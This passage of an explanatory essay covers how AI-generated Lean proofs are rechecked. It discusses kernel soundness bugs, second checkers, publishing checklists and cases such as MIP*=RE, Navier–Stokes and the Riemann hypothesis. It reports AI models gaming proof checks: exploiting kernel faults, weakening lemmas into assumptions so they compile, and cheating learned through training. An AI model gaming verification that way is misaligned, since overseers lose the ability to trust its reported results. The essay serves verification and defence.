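The best public evidence for a Seed-Prover system comes from Lean Eval, the benchmark from Lean's developers. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the service automatically checks each submission with Comparator before ranking it. An earlier version of the leaderboard ranked Seed Prover first, with 45 problems solved. Those 45 proofs have passed a stricter outside check than any reported for Seed Prover's olympiad files, but this does not verify the olympiad files themselves.

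The only outside run of an AlphaProof proof in the discussion Wieser started was Chow's failed attempt to compile one of the Putnam proofs on a newer version of Lean. Meiburg suggested a newer equivalent for the tactic that had changed, but nobody posted a follow-up, so the discussion contains no successful run. AlphaProof has only nine released proofs, so a complete recheck would be a small job, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have published one.

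Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F score still can't be checked because the released files contain only the problems. Vamshi and Yang reported a clean axiom audit for the smaller Goedel model, but it covered new proofs that they generated themselves.

### Private proofs on PutnamBench

Developers who don't want to put their proofs online can send the files to PutnamBench's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, who checks them privately and publishes the score. According to SafeVerify's documentation, the official PutnamBench leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions.

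An outside recheck is much better than relying on a laboratory's own check, because the rechecker compiles the proofs with a different program and compares them with the benchmark's statements. A maintainer who knows the problems well may also notice a statement that is too easy, as Tsoukalas did when reducing DeepSeek's total from 49 to 47. It is reasonable to believe that those 47 proofs are valid.

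But a reader cannot tell from a PutnamBench score alone which check the proofs passed. Only some entries were checked with SafeVerify, and Tsoukalas had not answered Rute's question about Comparator in that discussion by early January 2026. If someone later finds a fault in the checking tool or in Lean, outsiders cannot rerun the private proofs to see whether the fault affected them. They have to rely on the maintainer having kept the files and having time to rerun them.

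Outsiders also need to know which problems each system solved. In the discussion of Seed-Prover 1.5, Myers suggested that the few PutnamBench problems no AI had solved might contain errors that make them harder or impossible, but did not know of any public list of these problems. Zheng Yuan said ByteDance had used a language model to look for faulty statements. It had flagged some in the latest version of PutnamBench, but he said people had done little to confirm them. Publishing the names of the solved problems would help others look for these errors without leaking any proofs.

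If a model is public, outsiders can also run it themselves and check the proofs it produces. The Kimina team reported solving 10 PutnamBench problems with up to 192 attempts each, and Mert Ünsal, one of the developers, pointed out that anyone could reproduce the result with the released model. A new run might not solve exactly the same 10. For a closed model such as Seed-Prover 1.5, private checking by the maintainer may be the only outside evidence available.

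Lean Eval handles private proofs better. It links to the files when they are public, and when they are private, readers still know that each solution had to pass Comparator. This also works when there are too many proofs for a volunteer to reasonably read by hand. In a later version of the leaderboard, AxiomProver alone had solved 264 problems.

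## Errors in the Lean kernel and the use of a second checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two errors in the kernel, each of which could make it accept a proof of False. Every check described so far relies on that kernel, and one of the errors could let an invalid proof pass all of them, including Comparator. The remedy is to have a separately written kernel check the same proof.

### Exporting the proof as data

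A second kernel can't read Lean source, because it has no tactics and no elaborator. The official tool lean4export therefore writes the compiled declarations out as plain data. For the small theorem `test`, the command is:

```
lake env path/to/lean4export MyProof -- test > test.ndjson
```

WuProver's *lean4export*, a copy of the tool's instructions, gives the basic form of the export command. Reservoir's *lean4export* explains that naming a theorem after the double dash limits the export to that theorem and its dependencies. Without a named theorem, the tool exports the whole module and everything it imports, which for most AI proofs means all of Mathlib, a file of about 6 GB.

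Each line of the export file is a record in JSON, a common data format. Every piece of every expression gets its own record, and the records refer to each other by number. James Hanson found that the export of a one-line theorem about adding natural numbers is 572 lines long. Nobody is expected to read such a file. It contains no code for the checker to run, so nothing in the author's source can interfere with the check.

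*Export format*, a chapter of Chris Bailey's guide to writing a kernel, argues that nobody needs to trust the exporter, because the second checker prints the declarations it has checked in readable form. This works only if someone reads the output, and Rute showed, by redefining the plus sign, that a printed statement can mislead. A second kernel checks the proof but does not compare its statement with the intended one. The simplest way to do both is to run Comparator with `enable_nanoda` set to `true`.

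### How independent the other kernels are

nanoda is a kernel written in Rust. Chris Bailey (2024), in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, announced that it could check Lean 4 proofs, and thanked the Lean FRO for supporting the work. The user gives it a list of allowed axioms, and it prints the ones a proof uses. It also represents variables differently from the official kernel and stores its data more simply. The two programs are therefore unlikely to contain the same slip.

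The official kernel and a second checker such as nanoda could still share a misunderstanding, because nobody has written a full specification of what a Lean kernel should accept. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion of a public test site for Lean checkers, Joachim Breitner (2026) said that there was little guidance except the official kernel. When the site opened in January, the only problem it showed in nanoda was that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. This could not lead to a proof of False, but Bailey changed nanoda to match the official kernel anyway.

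lean4lean is much less independent. Carneiro wrote it in Lean and calls it an independent reimplementation in the paper about it. The test site's page *Checker "lean4lean"* states that it derives directly from the official C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". The second description is the better guide for a rechecker, since lean4lean turned out to have one of the July errors too.

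The main advantage of lean4lean is that it is written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it. Carneiro is trying to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic, and this work has already exposed one soundness bug. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. The more serious of the July errors involved inductive types.

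The Lean Kernel Arena, a test site for proof checkers, had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 entries by late November, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The number of independent kernels is smaller, because two entries are versions of the official kernel and the arena's page *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes that program as a modified copy of nanoda. Running both nanoda and nanobruijn on a proof would therefore provide less assurance than running two independent kernels.

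### The two errors fixed in July 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first error with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the error to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, such as Limperg's trick of writing a theorem directly into the environment. The error did not affect the recommended use of Comparator, which never runs the author's code in the same process as the kernel that does the final check.

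The second error was worse because the invalid proof survived export. It concerned nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check one part of certain unusual declarations of this kind. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes for the July 28 fix, confirms that the error could be exploited even through Comparator. The axiom list showed no sign of it either.

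A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a soundness bug in the Lean kernel. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura (2026) gives the timeline in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance, which contained no `sorry`. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the error. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it before they released it.

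Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. nanoda did not have the kernel's error, but that version had an unrelated one in how it handled projections, which read a single field out of a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported that error, and the current version no longer had it. The false proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part the official kernel never inspected.

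Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find errors like this. The two explanations could both be true, and Breitner's fits what followed. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, from August 10, list three more soundness errors and a possible fourth. One of the three also affected Comparator unless the user ran a checker such as nanoda as well.

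*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 blog post, explains that Kumar published the proof playfully while launching a company that uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat, and so could the AI model Claude. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, from the same week, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

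De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different error in each program, but that users need current versions of both. That seems right, although two kernels protect less well against someone looking for errors in both than against an accident. The errors were also in places where one might have expected them. Carneiro notes that Lean 3 never had a reported soundness bug in its kernel, and that some appeared when Lean 4 added features for speed. Two of his three examples of such features are nested inductive types and built-in projections.

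### What this means for proofs from 2024 and 2025

Replaying a proof on its original Lean version means using an old kernel. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as having the Collatz error. These include Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, and the 4.14.0 and 4.15.0 versions of SafeVerify for Seed-Prover and Kimina-Prover. The trial version 4.33.0-rc1 also has the error, despite its higher number.

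It is very unlikely that any of the released competition proofs depends on this error. Ordinary Lean source can't trigger it, because elaboration checks the missing part before the kernel sees the declaration. Thomas, a Lean programmer who co-wrote the September post, points out that writing the bad Collatz declaration as normal source produces an error. To exploit the flaw, a file must contain code that builds a declaration and passes it directly to the kernel. Proving an olympiad inequality doesn't require defining a new type, let alone in this way.

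By comparison, the fault that DeepSeek's smaller model exploited needed only a failed `apply?` and a lemma about cardinals, both of which a prover might write by chance. There is also a little direct evidence that the DeepSeek and Kimina models had not learned a general way to prove False. They could have used one on impossible problems, but they solved none of the faulty statements in the test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. That test was small and would have missed a trick that a model used only rarely.

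A rechecker can also quickly search an archive for terms such as `run_cmd`, `run_tac`, `elab` and `addDecl`, because code that passes declarations to the kernel has to use distinctive commands. A competition proof that contains none of these terms and imports only Mathlib almost certainly does not use the Collatz error. The search is somewhat less conclusive for the other error that affected Comparator, which involves the levels into which Lean sorts its types, because the release notes do not explain what triggers it.

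The risk is higher for large projects that define their own tactics, and for proofs by newer models. Max, the other author of the September post, is unsure whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the soundness bugs it has reported to the Lean FRO, or whether its models found some of them while gaming their training. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Max expects that one will, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, but thinks an exploit that gets past the kernel will look wrong under other kinds of inspection. Max also wins if the flaw is a subtly wrong statement, so the bet does not test the kernel alone.

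The best additional check for an old proof that matters is to build it on its original Lean version, export it, and run a current nanoda on the export. This uses a kernel without the known errors to check the same proof terms that the laboratory's files produce. lean4export has to match the Lean version that compiled the proof, but older copies of the tool write a different format from the one current checkers read, so someone may have to backport the newer exporter first. An old copy of nanoda would avoid that work but would probably still have the projection error. Even so, a proof not designed to deceive would be extraordinarily unlikely to hit separate errors in both old kernels.

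The other option is to port the proof to Lean 4.33.0 or later, where the official kernel has all of these fixes. Version 4.34.0 is better if the proof uses compiled code, because it also fixes the string error that Trail of Bits reported. However, the replay then checks an edited copy of the released proof.

### What a second check costs

The Lean Kernel Arena measures how much time and memory each checker needs to check all of Mathlib. It also tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The table shows five of its results from late November 2026.

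| Checker | Written in | Time for Mathlib | Memory | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB | 97 | 150 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB | 97 | 148; declined 2 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB | 97 | 143; rejected 7 |
| kiota | Rust | 36.8 minutes | 6.3 GB | 95; declined 2 | 147; declined 3 |
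| nano-lean | Rust | 1.05 minutes | 5.0 GB | 97 | 150 |

The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions a program executes, assuming 6 billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable. A checker that divides the work among several processors can finish sooner than its calculated time, and nanoda uses four threads in these tests.

A second check therefore takes little time. Sixteen minutes is about 3% of the nine hours of processor time that Ilin needed to compile Mathlib, although the two measurements come from different machines. Checking an export limited to one competition theorem should take much less time, since the export contains only the parts of Mathlib that the theorem uses. nano-lean is about 15 times faster than nanoda, but the saving hardly matters for a single recheck, and Comparator can run nanoda directly.

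The perfect scores on invalid proofs warrant some caution. The arena's page *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the test setup does not distinguish rejected proofs from other failures, so a crash would count as a correct rejection. The tests also cover only mistakes somebody has already thought of. The Collatz error is in every Lean 4 version before its fix, and no test had caught it.

Sometimes a checker declines a file, giving no verdict. Some checkers do this deliberately. The arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that stops with a special exit code when it reaches a declaration it does not support, to avoid wrongly rejecting a valid proof. The arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined, and leaves declined tests out of a checker's correctness score. Its page *Checker "kiota"* records that kiota ran for more than seven minutes on navier-stokes-euler, a 1.5 GB proof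 export, without reaching a verdict. Version changes can also cause a checker to decline files, as in February, when lean4lean began declining some after Breitner moved the tests to a newer version of Lean.

If the second checker declines a file, the rechecker should record that the file had no second check and try another kernel. A script that looks only for "rejected" would count the file as passed, so the script should require an explicit acceptance.

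A rejection by one kernel needs investigation before anyone reports the proof as invalid. lean4lean rejects navier-stokes-euler after 76 seconds, but the official kernel and nanoda both accept it, and the arena classes it as valid. lean4lean compares some of Lean's basic definitions with the ones it expects, so it can fail on a file from the wrong version of Lean. Running lean4lean on a known good proof from the same Lean version would show whether the version is the problem.

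## Publishing a proof so that strangers can recheck it

Much of the work in the 2025 rechecks went into recovering information the laboratories already had, such as which Mathlib commit a proof needed or where to find the original statement. A publisher can record this information in a few short files. A good example to follow is the template project of the Palomar registry, a public record of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026.

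### What a release should contain

| Publish | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| The complete source, with a main file that imports every proof | Outsiders have nothing to check, or the build skips the proof |
| `lean-toolchain`, the lakefile and `lake-manifest.json` | A valid proof fails on a newer Mathlib |
| A short file with the statement and the definitions it needs | The proof is of an easier theorem and nobody notices |
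| A Comparator configuration that names the theorems | A rechecker tests the wrong theorem or misses one |
| The allowed axioms, with a reason for any beyond the standard three | Readers learn too late that the proof relies on an assumption or on the compiler |
| Expected time, memory and disk space | A rechecker mistakes a crash for an invalid proof |
| The full commit hash, or a checksum for an archive | Two people unknowingly check different files |
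| A log of the publisher's own checks on that commit | Readers can't tell what "verified in Lean" refers to |
| A note on how the Lean proof relates to any written proof | Readers take the Lean check as evidence for a paper that argues differently |

Palomar uses Comparator's challenge and solution files, so a person has to read only the challenge, which may have at most 1,000 lines. The challenge may import only Lean's own library, Mathlib and two other libraries, and Palomar prominently flags any use of the last two. The proof may use any other library, as long as the project fixes its version.

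Publishers often leave out the time and memory a check needs, although these are easy to record. Palomar warns that even its toy project took up about 7.7 GiB of disk space, in 123,000 files, after a build. *The Four-Qubit Hyperbolic Quadric Has Contextuality Degree 315* (2026), a paper on quantum theory, gives a time for each Lean file, from 10 seconds for the basic definitions to 276 seconds for a file with 120 kernel calculations. If that last file is still running after an hour, the rechecker can suspect the machine before the proof. The proof also splits its calculations so that none is large, which makes it possible to avoid `native_decide`.

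A log can be very short. Here is a made-up one for the twin prime theorem used earlier as an example:

```
Commit:      9b3e... (all 40 characters)
Lean:        4.35.0, Mathlib commit from lake-manifest.json
Machine:     16 processors, 64 GB of memory
Build:       passed in 12 minutes, using Mathlib's cache
Comparator:  twins accepted by Lean's kernel and nanoda
Axioms:      propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound
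Peak memory: 11 GB
```

The log must be for the files that the publisher released. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book with a Lean companion, reports a build from scratch, an axiom check, and a comparison of 3,653 theorems with statements in a separate file, all for the released commit. It also reports that all 141 library modules passed `leanchecker --fresh`, but discloses that this replay was of an earlier commit and that the record of it is private. The release differs from that commit only by dropping two listed claims and one compared theorem, so the replay is still good evidence. A stranger who wants certainty can repeat it on the release. The author also wrote the tool that produced the main log, which is another reason to run a standard tool.

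### A component of MIP\* = RE

By the theorem MIP\* = RE, a referee can verify membership in any recursively enumerable language, including the halting problem, by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. One component of the proof concerns a test of whether the provers' answers are consistent with a single low-degree polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected the original proof of the theorem, so this component was a good candidate for formalization.

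*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized the theorem in 63 days under human supervision. The release meets most of the checklist. It fixes a snapshot from June 24, 2026, with 126,367 lines in 337 files, contains no `sorry`, and uses only the standard axioms. The project also has 68 axiom assertions and a separate repository for Comparator. It has been read more carefully than most AI proofs. A co-author of the original paper on the test read the main statements, and the team reviewed every definition those statements use, down to Lean's primitives.

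A publisher should not measure progress by the number of `sorry` placeholders, as the project's history shows. On April 29, only the main theorem still contained one, but 114 of the 283 statements the team was tracking were unfinished. Agents had turned some missing steps into assumptions, so that a lemma compiled by assuming the object it was supposed to construct. Another lemma was meant to provide projectors (a simple kind of quantum measurement) close to a given measurement on the same space. An early version could be satisfied by a projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space, which was easy to provide but useless for the next step. Restoring the proper statements raised the number of placeholders from one to ten before the last was removed on May 23.

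A full recheck of the main theorem would have exposed these faults, because the missing steps would have appeared either as `sorryAx` or as extra hypotheses in the theorem's statement. But someone who searched the repository for `sorry` in early May would have thought the proof was nearly finished.

The Lean theorem also differs slightly from the published one. Lu and colleagues recorded 25 places where the formalization and the paper disagreed, and they corrected two side conditions in the theorem. The release should include these notes, because anyone who compared the Lean statement with only the original paper would find a mismatch. Vidick has since used the library to complete a formal proof of all of MIP\* = RE.

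### Navier–Stokes and the paper that came with it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalization. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the formalization and its verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

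The Lean release is well prepared. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository's description, names Lean 4.34.0-rc2, gives the build commands and links to instructions for Comparator. It also states the theorem precisely, so readers can see at once that it involves an external force. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no suitable smooth solution exists for all time. OpenAI identifies this as alternatives C and D in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the prize problem, one for infinite space and one for a periodic setting.

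Leonardo de Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had run the proof through checkers they wrote themselves, and that it passed.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two sometimes prove different things in different ways (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026).

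Their first example concerns a periodic function F of two variables and an operator N that differentiates it in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper and the Lean code bound the result of undoing N as follows:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k. Undoing N can multiply the wave of frequency k by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. After both steps, the terms still shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻³, so their sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative.

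F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either bound requires. The Lean bound is weaker, but Lean accepted the whole proof, so the bound must be strong enough for the theorem if the theorem depends on it.

The second example is a bound on a pressure term, used to show that two solutions must be equal. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the bound in the Lean proof also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, a type of operator used to recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators and a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function's size by the size of its derivative. The easier route is an obvious choice for an AI that has to prove everything from Mathlib.

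Bastounis and colleagues also show how a Lean proof can hide a mistake. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a wrong argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof of the theorem using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so checking the Lean proof would not reveal the error in the original argument.

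Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs ordinary review because the Lean check doesn't guarantee the paper's reasoning. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They are right that it needs review, but this gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result concerns all possible texts, and a mathematician can still compare one paper with one repository, as they did.

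The repository's claim to formalize the paper's "results" is accurate if "results" means the main theorems. A sentence explaining that the Lean proof differs from the paper's argument would have prevented most of the confusion.

The study also shows why links to a proof need a fixed commit. It links to the first Lean theorem at commit f9e8bc5, where the theorem is on lines 1059 to 1080. The ChatGPT answer printed in the study places the theorem on lines 978 to 999, 81 lines earlier. ChatGPT was probably reading another version of the file. A reader given only the line numbers could find unrelated code.

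### Yang–Mills and a delayed release

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. It gave the proof to a committee of five outside physicists but published neither the written argument nor the Lean code. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post, quotes a timeline according to which OpenAI had finished the Lean formalization ten days before the announcement. A group of mathematicians that advises the company on how to release results called for the details immediately.

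The committee said it was satisfied on November 10 and released about a million lines of Lean with a validation and an assessment. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which they continued to withhold and released only later, after what they called "a good deal of controversy".

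*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, complains that the assessments mainly check whether the Lean statements match the claims in prose. But that check is the most useful thing experts can contribute to a recheck, because software can handle the rest. Its stronger complaint is that the assessments of OpenAI's related claims, about quarks and a proposed unified theory, are highly incomplete. It also disputes the view of OpenAI and the committee that the Yang–Mills theorem is half of the Millennium Prize problem. Rerunning Lean can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires, but anyone can now read the formal statement and join the debate.

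The committee wanted to be convinced before releasing anything. This is sensible for a paper that few people can read, but much less so for Lean code, whose logic strangers could have checked while the physicists studied the statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, in 14 archive files, without a conventional paper. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as explaining that a written version would have been a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

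The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They could move quickly largely because Mathlib already had a definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, which Lean users had examined long before anyone had a proof. Nobody had to write a trusted statement under pressure or persuade others to accept it. Mathlib is also the code's only direct dependency.

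The archives were less convenient than a repository with a commit hash. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that one outside project first confirmed that its copy matched Alpöge's release. Someone else put an unofficial mirror on GitHub.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the status of the checks on November 22, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives run times.

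| Check | Result by November 22 |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) | No errors |
| nanoda on the complete export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche on the complete export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean on every module | All passed, five of them only after a higher limit on calculation steps |
| Statement comparison for the five main theorems | Two independent tools found a match |
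| Official kernel on the complete export | Still running |
| End-to-end run | Still running |

The two unfinished checks are not a serious gap. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that every module had already passed a replay through Lean's kernel, that the five main theorems use only the standard axioms, and that dozens of people had rebuilt the project. The second kernels also read an export rather than Alpöge's own files.

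Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which is a stronger assurance than an ordinary second kernel provides. The times may not be the same on other machines. In the Lean Kernel Arena, nanoda takes 16 minutes to check Mathlib alone, so a run of 28 minutes on this proof probably used powerful hardware.

Sutherland also checked whether other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis would follow from the theorem, which is the kind of test Rute recommends for definitions.

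The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis. The main theorems also include a generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Readers who want to rely on that result should check that its statement has had the same scrutiny. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human fully understands the proof yet. Mathematicians who want to use its methods will need to understand it, although recheckers did not.

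### Palomar and Lean Eval

According to Terence Tao's announcement, *Palomar*, the registry exists because readers who don't know Lean well find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what its owner claims. Palomar works roughly like a preprint server for Lean proofs. Each entry refers to one commit of a GitHub repository, identified by its full 40-character hash, so later edits can't change what the registry checked.

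Palomar runs Comparator on that commit with Lean's kernel, nanoda and con-ron, and the submitter cannot switch any of them off. It scans the source files before running any of the submitted code. An AI model also compares the formal statements with the author's description of them. This may catch a mismatch but cannot replace a person who knows the subject.

Authors must also fill in a form about the proof's origin, the use of automation and any human review. The template's placeholder answers are deliberately invalid, so nobody can accidentally claim a review by leaving a default unchanged. For each source, the author must choose a relationship such as "formalizes", "adapts" or "independently-proves". The Navier–Stokes release lacked this information. Palomar warns that passing its checks does not establish that a result is new or important, matches its source, or has been peer-reviewed.

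*Lean Eval* solves a different problem, since it sets the statements that AI developers compete to prove. Lean's kernel and nanoda must both accept each proof. The benchmark's automatic tests also reject any problem file that the build would skip. A similar test for solutions would have caught the missing imports in Harmonic's olympiad project.

The service also deals sensibly with the fear of leakage. Developers can keep a proof private or schedule its release, and the service publishes the source of a scheduled proof two months after accepting it. They can later change a private proof to a scheduled one, but they can't reverse a scheduled release. The service keeps an encrypted copy of every submission, including failures, so its operators should be able to recheck a private proof if someone discovers a fault in Lean, though outsiders still can't. For an ordinary benchmark, a two-month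 delay seems a much better compromise than permanent secrecy.

### How strict the requirements should be

The Lean community was already debating standards before these large proofs arrived. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute asked for a thoroughly tested Comparator, agreed statements of open problems, and clear guidance for people who use Lean to claim a theorem. Rute had seen outsiders turn to Lean to prove that they were right, often with AI-written code that didn't compile. Rute would accept an axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thought that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

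Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would help with cranks, because he expected them to ignore it and believe their chatbot. Chris Henson agreed that no technology would solve that problem but still wanted a standard, easy tool. Honest people such as Boris Alexeev also needed help. He had posted proofs without realizing that they used `native_decide`, and had not known that the community's guidelines existed.

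Elliot Glazer wanted each well-known open problem to have a separate file that anyone could paste into Lean's web editor. Glazer imagined a website that would accept a proof of `RiemannHypothesis` and display either a congratulatory message or the first error. Rute thought the single-file format was too narrow because a serious author should be able to share a whole project. Alpöge's 175,187 files support Rute's view of the format, but Glazer was right that an agreed target makes a claim much quicker to judge.

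Agreeing on which formal statements to prove takes work. Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib. A bad formal statement can also do harm. In a January 2026 discussion (Wieser, Vergo and Skrivan, 2026), Tomas Skrivan looked into an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes. Its formal statement came from a collection that he recalled was mostly AI-generated and had many problems.

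The main objection to strict rules is that they burden honest authors to stop a kind of cheating that hardly anyone attempts. Rute shared this worry, noting that legitimate users mostly seemed to use Lean correctly. Palomar's rules do impose a real burden. Every file must use Lean's newer module system and have no more than 10,000 lines, and the project needs Lean 4.35.0-rc2 or later, the first version with the built-in Comparator command. OpenAI would have to port its Navier–Stokes files, written for Lean 4.34.0-rc2, before Palomar would accept them. Updating a sound proof from 2025 may take an author days without making the theorem any more certain.

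Timothy Chow suggested deciding first whom a check is meant to guard against, since a careless author, an AI that exploits bugs and a hostile government call for different precautions. That seems right. Publishing the source, the version files and an axiom list is reasonable for a mathematician with a modest lemma, but a laboratory that announces a famous theorem should do more, and some already do. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the Lean formalization of an earlier result on the zeta function passed Comparator.

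Chow also thought that famous conjectures were the easier case. Many people know what the Riemann hypothesis is, and Mathlib defines it. A referee who receives a preprint with one technical lemma "verified in Lean" has no such definition to compare with the formal statement, and may be the only person who ever reads that statement.
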